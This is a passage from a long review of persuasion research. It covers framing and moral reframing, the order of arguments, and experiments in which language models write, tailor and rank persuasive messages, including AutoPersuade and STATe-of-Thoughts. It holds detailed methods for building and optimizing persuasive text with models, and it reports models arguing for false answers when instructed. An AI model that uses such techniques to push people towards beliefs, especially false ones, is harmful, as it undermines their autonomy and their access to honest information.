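These measurements are weaker evidence than results from randomly assigning frames. Someone who has turned against the rally may call safety important to justify the change, so the attitude could be causing the importance rating. A safer test gives some readers all of a frame's facts before they see the frame. If the frame moves agreement by 2 points among these readers but by 6 points among ordinary readers, about 4 points probably came from the facts. Even this test assumes that learning the facts early doesn't change how people respond to the emphasis.

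### Competing frames

Most early framing experiments showed each participant one frame. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004) thought this exaggerated how easily frames sway people, because opponents in real debates answer each other. In their experiments, participants got a free-speech reason to allow a rally, a warning about violence, or both. People who heard both sides tended to choose the position that fitted their own principles.

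An average can hide opposite changes within a group. Suppose half of the group cares most about liberty and the other half about order. If hearing both frames raises support by 10 points in the first half and lowers it by 10 in the second, the average effect is zero, and the frames seem to have cancelled out even though support changed in both halves. To detect these changes, researchers have to measure people's values beforehand and test for an interaction between values and framing.

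Dennis Chong and Druckman (2007) found that the result of a contest between frames also depends on how strong the frames are. They tested frames about a hate group's rally and a proposal to limit a city's growth. Strong frames on opposite sides tended to cancel out, while a strong frame beat a weak one. A weak frame could even push people away from the side it supported when it appeared with a strong opposing frame. By Druckman's account, a warning about public safety from a credible source beat an appeal to free speech from a source that wasn't credible.

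The weak point of competition experiments is that researchers usually judge which frames are strong from people's ratings, which are a poor guide to actual effects. Druckman concedes that this comes close to calling persuasive messages persuasive. The experiments therefore do little to help a campaign predict which of two untested frames will win.

### Moral reframing

If people fall back on their principles, a campaigner might do better to defend a policy with values that its usual opponents hold, which is called moral reframing. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer (2013) tested this on environmental protection. Some participants saw a text and pictures about harm to nature, such as a forest reduced to stumps. Others saw a message about purity, with pictures such as filthy drinking water. Conservatives who saw the purity message were more favourable to environmental protection than those who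 saw the harm message, and the gap between conservatives and liberals largely disappeared with the purity message.

The two messages also described different problems. A conservative may object to dirty drinking water because it makes children ill, without caring much about purity. To show that the appeal to purity caused the effect, an experiment would need two texts about the same polluted river, one calling it dangerous and the other calling it defiled.

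Several later experiments support the general idea. Wolsko, Ariceaga and Seiden (2016) found that conservatives moved towards environmentalist views after reading appeals to patriotism, authority and purity. Voelkel, Mernyk and colleagues (2023) tested a fictional presidential candidate with left-wing economic policies in two experiments with 4,138 participants. Conservatives and moderates supported the candidate more when the platform appealed to family, tradition and patriotism than when it appealed to equality and social justice.

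Other evidence suggests the technique is less dependable than those results imply. Bayes and colleagues (2020) first encouraged Republicans to pursue a particular goal, such as being accurate or affirming their values, and then showed them a message about climate change. The moral message worked for those who wanted to affirm their values, and scientific information worked better for those who wanted to be accurate. In 2024 Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries, including a message based on the one by Wolsko and colleagues. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised support for climate policy the most, but only by 2.6%. The interventions mostly affected people who weren't sceptical about climate change, whereas moral reframing is meant for sceptics.

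In his review, Druckman cites work by Hersh and Schaffner showing that appeals to specific groups, such as born-again Christians or union members, tend to put off everyone else without persuading the group itself.

### Frames written by language models

A language model can ask what someone values and frame its case accordingly. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested this on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. In the information-tailored version, GPT-4 Turbo argued against the particular claim each participant had described. The values-tailored version used the same instructions but added a summary of the participant's values, which the model was told to use in its arguments without revealing that it had the summary. The effects of the two versions did not differ significantly.

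Only the first of the two experiments, with 1,170 people, included both versions. Its comparison group talked to a chatbot that told them they were wrong but had orders not to reason with them. Afterwards, everyone rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that fraud had changed the result. The supplement by Hopkins and colleagues gives these differences:

| Comparison | Difference in belief in fraud | Standard error |
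|---|---|---|
| Information version below plain statement | 3.73 points | 1.25 |
| Values version below plain statement | 2.41 points | 1.18 |
| Information version below values version | 1.32 points | 1.29 |

The 95% confidence interval in the last row runs from −1.2 to 3.9 points, so the information version could be far more effective than the values version or slightly less effective. With a standard error of 1.29 points, the experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference was 3.6 points or more (2.8 × 1.29). That is nearly as large as the information version's advantage over the plain statement. Detecting a 1-point difference with the same probability would take about 13 times as many people.

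To show that two versions work equally well, researchers must first choose the largest difference they will ignore. If that is 2 points, the usual test requires the 90% confidence interval to lie between −2 and 2. Here the interval runs from −0.8 to 3.4, so the experiment doesn't show that the versions differ or that they work equally well.

Both versions rebutted the participant's own claim, so comparing them tests whether appeals to values add anything to a tailored rebuttal, not how facts compare with values. In the comparison with the plain statement, the model may have affected the results as well as the arguments, because a newer model, GPT-4o, delivered the statement.

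An earlier and larger experiment also found no advantage in fitting messages to readers. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write political messages for 8,587 people, using personal details to target some of the messages. The targeted messages raised agreement by 4.8 points and the untargeted ones by 6.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Targeting may change a message's frame, tone and evidence together, so this result is only an indirect test of frames. Few experiments have had a model write many arguments from the same facts, assigned the frame at random and measured beliefs afterwards.

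The facts in a dialogue may explain why so many versions of it work about equally well. *Just the Facts* tested eight versions of an AI conversation about conspiracy theories with 1,297 people and reports that the effect held up under most of the changes. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) gave Republicans a large amount of accurate, balanced information about election fraud. Their confidence in US elections rose substantially and durably, as did their belief that the 2020 and 2024 elections were free of widespread fraud. The values-tailored dialogue may therefore have worked mainly through facts that the other version also contained.

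## What the order of arguments does

The order of arguments raises three separate questions: where to put the strongest point in a single message, such as a leaflet; whether a side in a debate gains by speaking first or last; and how a persuader's earlier arguments affect the way people judge later ones. Knowing who should speak first in a debate may not help someone arrange a leaflet. In each case, primacy means that whatever comes first has more influence, and recency means that whatever comes last does.

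### Who should speak first

In 1925 the psychologist Frederick Lund had students read a case for each side of a controversial question and varied which side came first. The side they read first had more influence on their final opinions, and Lund called this a "law of primacy in persuasion". Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale returned to the question in their 1957 book *The Order of Presentation in Persuasion*. Hovland and Wallace Mandell repeated Lund's test with new groups, but their results did not support the law. The encyclopedia entry *Primacy/Recency Effects* reports that many studies of the time found primacy, others found recency and some found neither.

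In an experiment Abraham Luchins contributed to the same book, people read two paragraphs about a boy called Jim, who is sociable in one and keeps to himself in the other. 78% of readers called Jim friendly when the sociable paragraph came first, compared with 18% when it came second. If readers did arithmetic between the paragraphs, this primacy effect weakened and could turn into a recency effect, with the second paragraph counting for more. Readers knew nothing else about Jim, so the first paragraph shaped how they understood the second. Most people already have opinions about taxes or plastic bags, which makes such a large effect less likely on those topics.

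Norman Miller and Donald Campbell (1959) suspected that timing explained the contradictory results. They edited the transcript of a lawsuit over a defective vaporizer into two blocks, one with all the material supporting the plaintiff and one with the defendant's material (LibreTexts, *Primacy and Recency Effects*). Participants received the blocks in either order, back to back or a week apart, and gave their opinions immediately afterwards or a week later.

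Forgetting can explain recency, since the earlier message has had longer to fade. Because forgetting can't explain primacy, Miller and Campbell also assumed that the first message leaves a more lasting impression. The effects in this table are invented to show how the two assumptions combine, but the last column gives the pattern Miller and Campbell found.

| Messages | Opinions measured | Remaining effect of first message | Remaining effect of second message | Result |
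|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back to back | At once | 8 | 8 | No clear order effect |
| Back to back | A week later | 5 | 3 | Primacy |
| A week apart | At once | 5 | 8 | Recency |
| A week apart | A week later | 4 | 3 | No clear order effect |

A candidate should therefore prefer to speak last if the speeches are a week apart and people vote right after the second. If both candidates speak on the same evening and the vote is a week later, speaking first may be better. Chong and Druckman found a similar effect in 2010 with political messages days or weeks apart. Most people gave more weight to the latest message, because the effects of earlier ones had faded. People who thought carefully about each message as it arrived tended to keep their first opinion.

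In two experiments, Haugtvedt and Wegener (1994), in *Message Order Effects in Persuasion*, varied the order of two opposing messages and how much the topic mattered to participants personally. When the situation encouraged a lot of thought, the first message had more influence on final judgements (primacy), and when it encouraged little, the last one did (recency). They argue that thinking hard about a message produces an opinion strong enough to resist the next one. Richard Petty and colleagues (2001) found that motivated readers showed more primacy only when each side's arguments came in a separate block. When the text didn't clearly divide the two sides, these readers showed more recency.

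### Where the strongest point goes

The points in a leaflet all support the same conclusion, unlike the two sides of a debate. Rearranging those points can matter only if a point's influence depends on its position, or if one point changes how readers understand the next.

In the 1950s, speech researchers such as Halbert Gulley and David Berlo compared speeches with the strongest argument at the beginning, in the middle and at the end. In his textbook *Persuasion*, O'Keefe concludes from such experiments that the arrangement makes little difference. He still sees a reason to put the strongest argument first, because the speaker may run out of time. Readers can also stop early. A survey that makes participants read to the end can't detect this advantage of putting the strongest argument first, which could be the main effect of order in a real leaflet.

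### A model of step-by-step updating

Order wouldn't normally matter to someone who followed Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. In this formula, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds that a claim is true. If one piece triples the odds and another cuts them to a third, the odds end up where they started, whichever comes first. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (Allahverdyan and Galstyan, 2014) cites order effects as one sign that people don't follow this rule when they revise their opinions. However, a reader who did follow it could still respond to order by treating it as information, for instance by assuming that writers put their best point first.

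Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn (1992) proposed an influential alternative, the belief-adjustment model. A person holds a belief *S* between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true) and adjusts it after each piece of evidence:

*S*ₖ = *S*ₖ₋₁ + *w*ₖ*s*ₖ

Here *S*ₖ₋₁ is the belief before the *k*th piece of evidence, *s*ₖ is the strength of that evidence, from −1 to +1, and *w*ₖ is its weight. In the simplest version, evidence in favour has a weight of 1 − *S*ₖ₋₁ and evidence against has a weight of *S*ₖ₋₁. The same evidence against a claim therefore has more impact on someone who believes the claim strongly. In *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues set out to test this hypothesis on experts.

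Suppose someone starts at 0.5 and meets one piece of evidence for the claim and one against it, each with a strength of 0.4.

- For, then against: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, then 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.42.
- Against, then for: 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3, then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58.

Whichever evidence comes last has more influence, so the model predicts recency. The two final beliefs differ by 0.16, which is 0.4 × 0.4. In this version of the model, the difference equals the product of the two strengths, whatever the starting belief. Two pieces of evidence with a strength of 0.2 each would produce a difference of only 0.04.

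If both pieces of evidence support the claim, their order doesn't affect the final belief. With strengths of 0.4 and 0.2, the belief rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and then 0.76 if the stronger piece comes first, and from 0.5 to 0.6 and then 0.76 if the weaker one does. On this account, the order of points in a one-sided leaflet wouldn't change how strongly readers end up believing its claim.

But that conclusion depends on readers adding up the evidence. Hogarth and Einhorn also describe tasks in which people average it, so that each item moves the belief towards the item's own value. Suppose a reader starts with a belief of 0.5, a strong point has a value of 0.9 and a weaker one 0.7, and each point moves the belief halfway to its value. If the strong point comes first, the belief rises to 0.7 and the weaker point doesn't change it. If the weaker point comes first, the belief rises to 0.6 and then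 to 0.75. A leaflet for readers who average should therefore end with its strongest point.

The model can also produce primacy if people respond less to later evidence, perhaps because a long series tires them. In the example with conflicting evidence, halving the weight of the second piece gives a final belief of 0.56 when the supporting evidence comes first and 0.44 when it comes last. Hogarth and Einhorn also expected primacy when people read a few simple items and give a single judgement at the end, because the first item sets a starting point and people adjust it for all the others together.

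Experiments that ask for a judgement after every item have often found the predicted recency effect. *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* (2012) describes a study by Bergus and colleagues in which 315 physicians estimated the probability that a woman had an infection. Their initial estimate was 0.67. Physicians who saw her history and physical examination first raised their estimate to 0.78, then lowered it to 0.51 after seeing the laboratory results. Those who saw the laboratory results first lowered their estimate to 0.44, then raised it to 0.59 after seeing the history and examination. The two groups' final estimates differed by 0.08 (p = 0.03), although both had seen the same information.

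These figures allow a rough check of the model. The history raised the estimate from 0.67 by a third of the distance to 1, and the laboratory results lowered the initial estimate by 34%. If each had the same proportional effect when presented second, the model predicts final estimates of 0.51 and 0.63. The 0.51 matches the physicians' answer, but the 0.63 is 0.04 too high, so the model somewhat overestimates the order effect.

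In *Order effects and the extent of substantive testing*, 57 auditors assessed a company's internal controls from two positive and two negative pieces of evidence, revising their judgement after each one. They showed recency, giving more weight to later evidence. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) also found recency when the evidence conflicted. The effect was larger when the items differed more in value, as the product of strengths implies, and it persisted after participants were trained in the task.

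A competing model uses the mathematics of quantum theory. *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* describes an experiment in which 291 people judged criminal cases with strong or weak arguments from the prosecution and defence, in both orders. The quantum model fitted their judgements better than two earlier models of order effects with the same number of adjustable parameters.

Asking readers for a judgement after every item may help to create a recency effect. In an experiment with 516 Germans who believed in homeopathy, most participants read about individual studies in its favour and about the scientific consensus against it. Some also rated the trustworthiness of homeopathy research between the two texts. In that group, reading the favourable studies first made people 18 percentage points more likely to reject homeopathy at the end than reading the consensus first. Without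 the rating in between, order made no significant difference. The rating may have encouraged people to update their views after each text, or people who had just called the research trustworthy may have felt obliged to accept its overall conclusion. Either way, researchers who want to know how order affects ordinary readers shouldn't ask them questions between texts.

### Three claims in six orders

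To test order within one argument, a researcher can write three claims that each make sense alone:

- **A:** Sea turtles die after swallowing plastic bags.
- **B:** Many home recycling schemes do not accept plastic bags.
- **C:** Shops in California already manage under a ban on plastic bags.

Every text starts with "The council should ban plastic bags" and then gives the claims in one of their six possible orders. The researcher randomly assigns readers to the orders and afterwards asks them how far they agree with the ban, from 0 to 100. Suppose the averages are:

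| Order | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 62 |
| A, C, B | 61 |
| B, A, C | 60 |
| B, C, A | 58 |
| C, A, B | 59 |
| C, B, A | 57 |

If the groups are the same size, the effect of putting A first is the average of the first two rows minus the average of the other four, or 61.5 − 58.5 = 3 points. The same calculation gives −0.75 points for B and −2.25 for C. These three effects always add up to zero because every text starts with one of the claims. The design can therefore show which claim is best to start with, but not that coming first helps all three.

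Average agreement falls from 61.5 when A comes first to 59.5 when it comes second and 57.5 when it comes last. To interpret this as primacy, the researcher has to know that A is the strongest claim. To measure the strength of each claim, three more groups could each read a single claim, and a control group could read none. If A were the weakest, the same averages would suggest that the argument works best when it builds up to stronger claims.

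Using all six orders counterbalances the design, so each claim appears equally often in each position. Each claim also comes directly after each of the others equally often. A researcher who used only ABC, BCA and CAB would still have every claim once in every position, but A would never come directly after B. If news about turtles made the recycling claim more convincing, the researcher could mistake this for an effect of position.

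Four claims can be arranged in 24 orders and five in 120, but a well-chosen subset can be enough. For four claims, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB place each claim once in each position and once directly after each of the others. Counterbalancing is also useful in studies that don't test order. Someone comparing stories with statistics can vary the order of the points in the same way for both, so that neither type always gets the better position.

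Under the assumptions in the earlier sample-size calculations, an experiment would need about 22,000 readers in total to detect a 1-point effect of putting A first, or 7,900 if it adjusts for their earlier answers. Comparing each order with every other would take far more. The result would apply only to these three claims. Testing whether strong points generally work better when they come first would require many sets of claims on many issues.

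Connecting words cause problems when arguments are reordered, as they do in templates. Readers take "worse still" to mean that the next point is stronger than the last, and "finally" to mean that the argument is about to end. A researcher can leave these words out or attach neutral phrases to positions instead of claims, so that every text has "One reason is that", "Another is that" and "A third is that" in the same places. Asking a model to smooth each version separately is riskier, because the model may strengthen a claim in one order and soften it in another.

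A claim that depends on another must come after it, even when no connecting words link the two. "This costs the town £90,000 a year" makes no sense before readers know what "this" is, and an answer to an objection can't come before the objection. If an argument has three claims, A, B and C, and B must follow A, the only possible orders are ABC, ACB and CAB. A comes first whenever C doesn't, so the researcher can't separate the effect of putting A first from the effect of moving C out of first place. The researcher can rewrite the dependent claim so that it stands alone, or keep A and B together as a block and test whether the block should come before or after C.

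When a model writes an argument step by step, moving one step can change the wording of every later step. The measured effect then reflects both order and content, unless the researcher generates the claims first and rearranges the finished sentences.

### Ten questions from the same persuader

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which participants encountered the same persuader ten times. In the main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some took it alone. The others chatted about each question with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with another participant, who earned money for persuading them. The persuader had to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one, chosen at random.

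The outcome was compliance, the share of questions on which people chose the answer the persuader argued for. Overall compliance was 67.5% with Claude and 59.9% with human persuaders. Compliance with human persuaders stayed level across the questions, but Claude's advantage shrank by about 1 point per question, from about 13 points on the first to roughly 4 on the tenth. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 started about 7 points above the human persuaders from the first experiment and lost about 0.8 points per question, so it had no advantage by the end.

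The decline occurred mostly when the model argued for the wrong answer. Compliance with Claude's false arguments fell by 1.58 points per question, or about 14 points over the whole quiz. Compliance with its arguments for the right answer fell by 0.45 points per question, which could have been due to chance. DeepSeek's results were similar.

Liu and colleagues suggest that people learned to distrust the models. Among participants who had stayed at least 80% confident in the correct answer while the model argued against it, later compliance with Claude was 60.5%, down from 72.6%. Compliance with human persuaders barely changed after the same experience. Participants may also have begun to recognise Claude's rhetorical technique, since a newer Claude model counted an average of 5.3 repetitive rhetorical features in Claude's conversations and 3.1 in those of human persuaders.

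These analyses were exploratory, and people who stay confident under pressure may differ from others in ways besides confidence. False arguments were assigned to questions at random, so a researcher could run a stronger test by comparing people who got several of them early with people who got them late. If early false arguments reduced compliance with later true ones, that would be good evidence that people had learned to distrust the persuader.

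The participants heard different arguments on different questions, so this isn't strictly an order effect, but it matters for anyone who shows each participant several arguments. If readers grow warier as a session goes on, whichever text usually comes last will look weaker than it is. Researchers should therefore randomise and record each text's place in the session.

### Position bias in model judges

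Instead of recruiting thousands of readers, a researcher could ask a model to judge whether ABC or CBA is the better argument. But many models favour whichever text comes first in the prompt, or whichever comes last. Suppose a judge has no preference between the two arguments but picks the first one it reads 60% of the time. If the researcher always lists ABC first, ABC wins 60% of the comparisons and looks like the better argument. If the researcher lists each pair both ways, ABC wins 60% of the comparisons when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, which averages to the correct 50%.

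Swapping the texts is enough here because both versions contain the same words. When the texts differ in content, it may not be. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, gave Google's Gemma 4-e4b model two conflicting notes, such as one recommending Agile and one recommending Waterfall, which are two ways of managing a project. One note was older and the other newer. Fitch then measured how strongly the model preferred one word to the other, in log-odds, where 0 means no preference. Suppose the model leans towards the word "Waterfall" by 0.6 in any context, towards the newer note by 0.8 and towards the first note by 0.4. The four possible arrangements then give these results:

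| Arrangement | First note | Second note | Preference for Waterfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e*₁ | Older, Agile | Newer, Waterfall | 1.0 |
| *e*₂ | Newer, Waterfall | Older, Agile | 1.8 |
| *e*₃ | Older, Waterfall | Newer, Agile | 0.2 |
| *e*₄ | Newer, Agile | Older, Waterfall | −0.6 |

Swapping only the notes and averaging *e*₁ and *e*₂ gives 1.4, which overestimates the model's preference for newer notes because it includes the model's preference for the word "Waterfall". With all four arrangements, the preference for the newer note is (*e*₁ + *e*₂ − *e*₃ − *e*₄)/4 = 0.8. The position effect is (*e*₁ − *e*₂ − *e*₃ + *e*₄)/4 = −0.4, where a negative number means the model favours the first note.

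In Fitch's experiment, with 13 pairs of words, the model favoured the first note in all ten versions of the test. The effect ranged from −0.17 to −0.88 depending on the wording. A model with no other preference would then give the first note's answer a probability of between 54% and 71%. In a direct comparison, describing a source as an official guideline or a recent update had about four times as much effect as position.

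The position effect was larger when the two notes differed only in the recommended word. Two arrangements of the same argument are also nearly identical, so position bias could be especially strong in comparisons between them. But Fitch tested which of two sources one model followed, and a model that judges the quality of arguments may behave differently.

Even when the order of the texts is swapped, a model judge may give too much weight to the first point within each text. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed one piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of ten items and filled the other places with neutral text. In four of the model versions tested, the evidence changed the model's stated belief more when it came first. A judge with this tendency would prefer arguments that open with their best evidence, even if the order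 made no difference to human readers. The same design could test people, and unlike the six-order design, it would show the effect of one claim's position without moving any other claims.

### The missing human evidence

Researchers have randomly varied the strategies, frames and personal details in arguments written by language models. No experiment seems to have randomly varied the order of the points and measured readers' beliefs before and after. The sequences of rhetorical steps that Bamberger and colleagues used help predict which arguments a model judge prefers, but they don't show which order changes people's minds. Order is hard to test in live conversations because what a participant says partly determines which point comes next.

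The older experiments mostly compared opposing messages, so they are little help in deciding how to order three arguments for the same policy. Any effect of order is also likely to be small. If a model's message moves agreement by 3 points and the best opening adds a fifth to that, the difference is 0.6 points. Detecting it with the six-order design would take about 61,000 readers, or 22,000 if the analysis adjusts for their earlier answers.

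## Varying structure, topic and order together

A writer chooses an argument's topics, structure and order together, and each choice can affect how well the others work. A concession might help halfway through a leaflet but hurt in its first line. Experiments that vary one feature at a time would miss this. Researchers have therefore used language models to write large collections of arguments that differ in many ways at once, and looked for what the most successful ones have in common.

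### Themes in arguments for veganism

Saenger, Hinck and colleagues (2024), in *AutoPersuade*, collected 1,309 short arguments for veganism. GPT-4 produced most of them by shortening 93 arguments, largely from the websites of animal-rights campaigns, to about 280 characters and rewriting them in more and less persuasive versions. It wrote the other 100 without a source. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for paid online tasks, saw 5,180 pairs of arguments and chose the more persuasive one in each. The researchers turned these choices into Bradley–Terry scores.

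To find out what the winners had in common, they converted each argument into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and fitted a topic model, which describes every text as a mixture of a few recurring themes. An ordinary topic model looks only for themes that summarise the texts. This one also looks for themes that predict the scores, by minimising

*L* = *α* × ½‖*M* − *WB*‖² + (1 − *α*) × ½‖*Y* − *Wγ*‖²

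Here *M* contains the numbers for all the texts, *Y* contains their scores, and *W* records how strongly each theme is present in each text. The first term is the error in reconstructing *M* from the themes using *B*, and the second is the error in predicting *Y* from the themes using *γ*. Saenger and colleagues set *α* to 0.5 and used ten themes, which they named by reading the arguments where each theme was strongest. They used two-thirds of the arguments to find the themes and the remaining third to estimate the effects, so they never tested a theme on the texts that had suggested it.

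| Theme | Effect of one more unit on an argument's score |
|---|---|
| Inefficient use of resources | 0.13 |
| Health benefits | 0.10 |
| Individual responsibility | 0.06 |
| Answering criticism of veganism | −0.09 |
| Morality and justifications for eating meat | −0.13 |
| Animal rights | −0.18 |

The other four themes, including climate change and animal suffering, had no clear effect. The directions of the effects are more reliable than their sizes, because a theme has no natural unit of measurement.

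The researchers then tested the estimates on new arguments. GPT-4 rewrote randomly chosen arguments to say either more or less about the inefficient use of resources, and 100 people compared the new versions with the originals. Versions with more of the theme won 69.7% of their comparisons, and versions with less won 31.7%. Length could explain part of this result if the versions with more of the theme were also longer, because in the main analysis 25 extra characters raised an argument's score about as much as one more unit of the theme.

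Improving the best arguments was harder. GPT-4 combined pairs of top-scoring arguments, and the researchers kept 30 combinations with high predicted scores. In a tournament among 100 arguments, the combinations won 54.0% of their comparisons with other types of argument, while the 45 best original arguments won 45.4%. But when people compared the combinations directly with their source arguments, the combinations won only 48.5% of the time. Saenger and colleagues conclude that their method is better at explaining what works on average than at finding the best argument.

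The themes describe what an argument discusses, but not whether a point appears as an example or a concession, or which point comes first. Also, a topic model can find only themes already in the collection.

### Building an argument in three steps

For the three-step arguments in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger and colleagues chose the features first and had a model write text to match. The ten structures have these fixed openings:

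| Structure | Opening words |
|---|---|
| Cause and effect | Therefore |
| Condition | If |
| Concession or contrast | However |
| Addition | Moreover |
| Evidence or authority | Evidence shows that |
| Example | For example |
| Clarification | In other words |
| Emphasis | Importantly |
| Sequence | Next |
| Conclusion | In conclusion |

A program called the controller picks the combinations of structure and subtopic to try at each step. The software then inserts a private note about the subtopic and the opening words of a sentence into the language model's unfinished answer. When the subtopic is the success of existing bans, for instance, the note mentions Rwanda, Kenya and the EU. If the opening words are "For example", the model has to continue the sentence from there. This gives more control than asking for an example, but it requires a model that accepts such insertions, and the main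 commercial models generally don't. Bamberger and colleagues used Qwen3-30B, which anyone can download.

Another model scores the partial arguments, and the software discards the weaker ones. In the main experiment, each run started with all 100 combinations as first steps. The software added every possible second step to these, which gave 10,000 partial arguments, and kept the 250 highest-scoring ones. It then added every possible third step, which gave 25,000, and again kept 250. The language model then turned each set of three steps into a finished argument. Twenty runs produced 5,000 arguments for each of five proposals: a ban on single-use plastics, a minimum age of 16 for social media, a universal basic income, a tax on meat and an end to standardised tests as the main measure of students' performance.

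Inserted guidance also makes a model's answers more varied. In a separate test, Qwen3-30B answered each of 90 prompts eight times, with inserted notes that called for different personalities and audiences. On average, 4.57 of the eight answers were meaningfully different, compared with 1.98 when the model answered without guidance. The best alternative, which listed the same options in the prompt and had the model reason before answering, averaged 3.33. The answers with inserted notes also received the highest quality scores.

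### How much control survived the writing

The last stage can undo the control achieved in the steps. Bamberger and colleagues compared three sets of instructions for this stage. With strict writing, the model copied the steps almost word for word. Light rephrasing let it change the wording but not the order. Free rewriting let it reorganise the material as long as it kept the same ideas. GPT-5-mini then checked 1,000 arguments about plastics from each version.

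| Check | Strict writing | Light rephrasing | Free rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step has the chosen structure | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Step has the chosen subtopic | 87.8% | 74.4% | 86.4% |
| Finished argument has the structure | 96.2% | 67.1% | 63.4% |
| Finished argument has the subtopic | 93.5% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| All three steps appear in the chosen order | 87.9% | 64.7% | 80.0% |

The near-perfect results for structure in the steps are less impressive than they look, because the software supplied the opening words and the instructions for the check named them. A step could pass because it began with "For example", however poor the example was. Even under strict writing, about one argument in eight lost a step or changed the order. Light rephrasing preserved the order less well than free rewriting did, although its instructions required the model to keep it.

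Topics were easier to control when they were specific. Bamberger and colleagues repeated the strict version with ten general subtopics, such as "ethical principles", that could apply to any policy. The share of steps that discussed the chosen subtopic fell from 87.8% to 49.8%, and for "justice and fairness" it was only 2.7%. The lowest share for any specific subtopic was 75.3%, for the failure of recycling. Structure was barely affected, with 96.9% of steps passing. In an experiment that used the general subtopics, about half the steps would lack the frame being tested.

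### Predicting which arguments a model prefers

For each proposal and way of writing, a model judge compared 50,000 random pairs of arguments, which gave every argument a Bradley–Terry score. Bamberger and colleagues then used regressions to predict these scores from the choices behind each argument.

An argument might concede the cost of a ban, give an example of a successful one and end with the consequences for marine life. The simplest regression uses only the argument's length. The next regressions add which structures and subtopics are present, regardless of where they occur. The fullest regression also includes that the example came second, was about existing bans and followed a concession. There are about 760 possible features, so the researchers used LASSO, which shrinks the coefficients of unhelpful features to zero.

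They fitted the regressions to 60% of the arguments and tested them on the other 40%. For the plastics ban, the table gives each regression's *R*², the share of variation in the test scores that it predicted.

| Information in the regression | Strict writing | Light rephrasing | Free rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.478 | 0.345 | 0.200 |
| Length and structures present | 0.539 | 0.363 | 0.220 |
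| Length and subtopics present | 0.627 | 0.610 | 0.611 |
| Length, structures and subtopics present | 0.697 | 0.615 | 0.613 |
| Also position, pairings and transitions | 0.760 | 0.626 | 0.614 |

Under strict writing, length alone predicted almost half of the variation, and the fullest regression predicted about three-quarters. It outperformed the regression that used only length and presence by 0.063 for plastics and by between 0.02 and 0.12 across all five proposals. Under free rewriting, the difference for plastics was 0.001.

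The 0.063 reflects both order and the pairing of structures with subtopics, which stays the same wherever a step appears. The fixed openings may also exaggerate the importance of position. Bamberger and colleagues acknowledge that "Therefore" and "However" can sound unnatural at the start of an argument. A judge that marked down such openings would make position look important even if order made no difference in well-written arguments. Free rewriting lets the model repair the openings, which may be one reason the gain almost vanished.

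The regressions also show associations, not effects. Because the software discarded weak partial arguments, which second steps survived depended on the first step. Suppose a concession has no effect on quality but survives only after an unusually well-written first step. Arguments with a concession as the second step would then score higher because of their first steps, but the regression would show a positive coefficient for the concession. Adjusting for the first step's structure and subtopic wouldn't fully solve this, since those labels don't measure how well the model wrote that step.

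The split between training and test data also made prediction easier. Bamberger and colleagues assigned individual arguments, not whole runs, to the two sets. Arguments from the same run can share their first or second steps, so a regression could be trained on one argument and tested on a very similar one. The researchers say that the *R*² figures apply to new arguments from the same process, not to independent runs. Training on 12 of the 20 runs and testing on the other eight would be a stricter test.

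### Testing new sequences

Bamberger and colleagues used the fullest regression to predict a score for each of the million possible sequences, then chose the 50 with the highest predicted scores that weren't in the original data. They generated five arguments from each sequence and had GPT-5-mini compare them with other arguments about plastics. To keep length from affecting the result, they compared only arguments whose lengths differed by at most five characters.

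| Comparison group | Strict writing | Light rephrasing | Free rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random new sequences | 78.7% | 73.2% | 81.0% |
| Random sequences using only the three best subtopics | 63.3% | 61.4% | 67.2% |
| Best 5% of the original arguments | 68.0% | 35.7% | 30.7% |

Each percentage is the share of comparisons won by arguments from the chosen sequences. Under strict writing, the 95% intervals were 74% to 83%, 57% to 69% and 61% to 75%, from top to bottom. Before anyone had generated the arguments, the regression could therefore pick out sequences that the judge would favor. This is better evidence of its predictive ability than a high *R*² on related texts.

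The 68.0% result against the best original arguments needs more caution because it leaves out many of the longest ones. The best arguments tended to be long, and under strict writing only 102 of the 250 had a partner of similar length. With looser writing, the chosen sequences lost most comparisons with these arguments.

It is also unclear how much order contributed. Under free rewriting, position and transitions added almost nothing to the regression, yet the chosen sequences beat the random mixtures of good subtopics by at least as much as they did under strict writing. Their advantage may have come from something simpler, such as using the strongest subtopic more than once. Comparing each chosen sequence with the same three steps in a different order would have isolated the effect of order.

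### Do people agree with the model judge?

So far, "better" has meant that a model preferred the argument. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) describes a test that also uses models in place of people. One model argues for false claims using eleven strategies, and the test measures whether another model believes the claims.

Bamberger and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-5-mini, with 288 people on 50 pairs of arguments about plastics. Each person read ten pairs and chose the more persuasive argument in each. GPT-5-mini agreed with the majority of people on 72.0% of the pairs. Two people who judged the same pair agreed only 56.0% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

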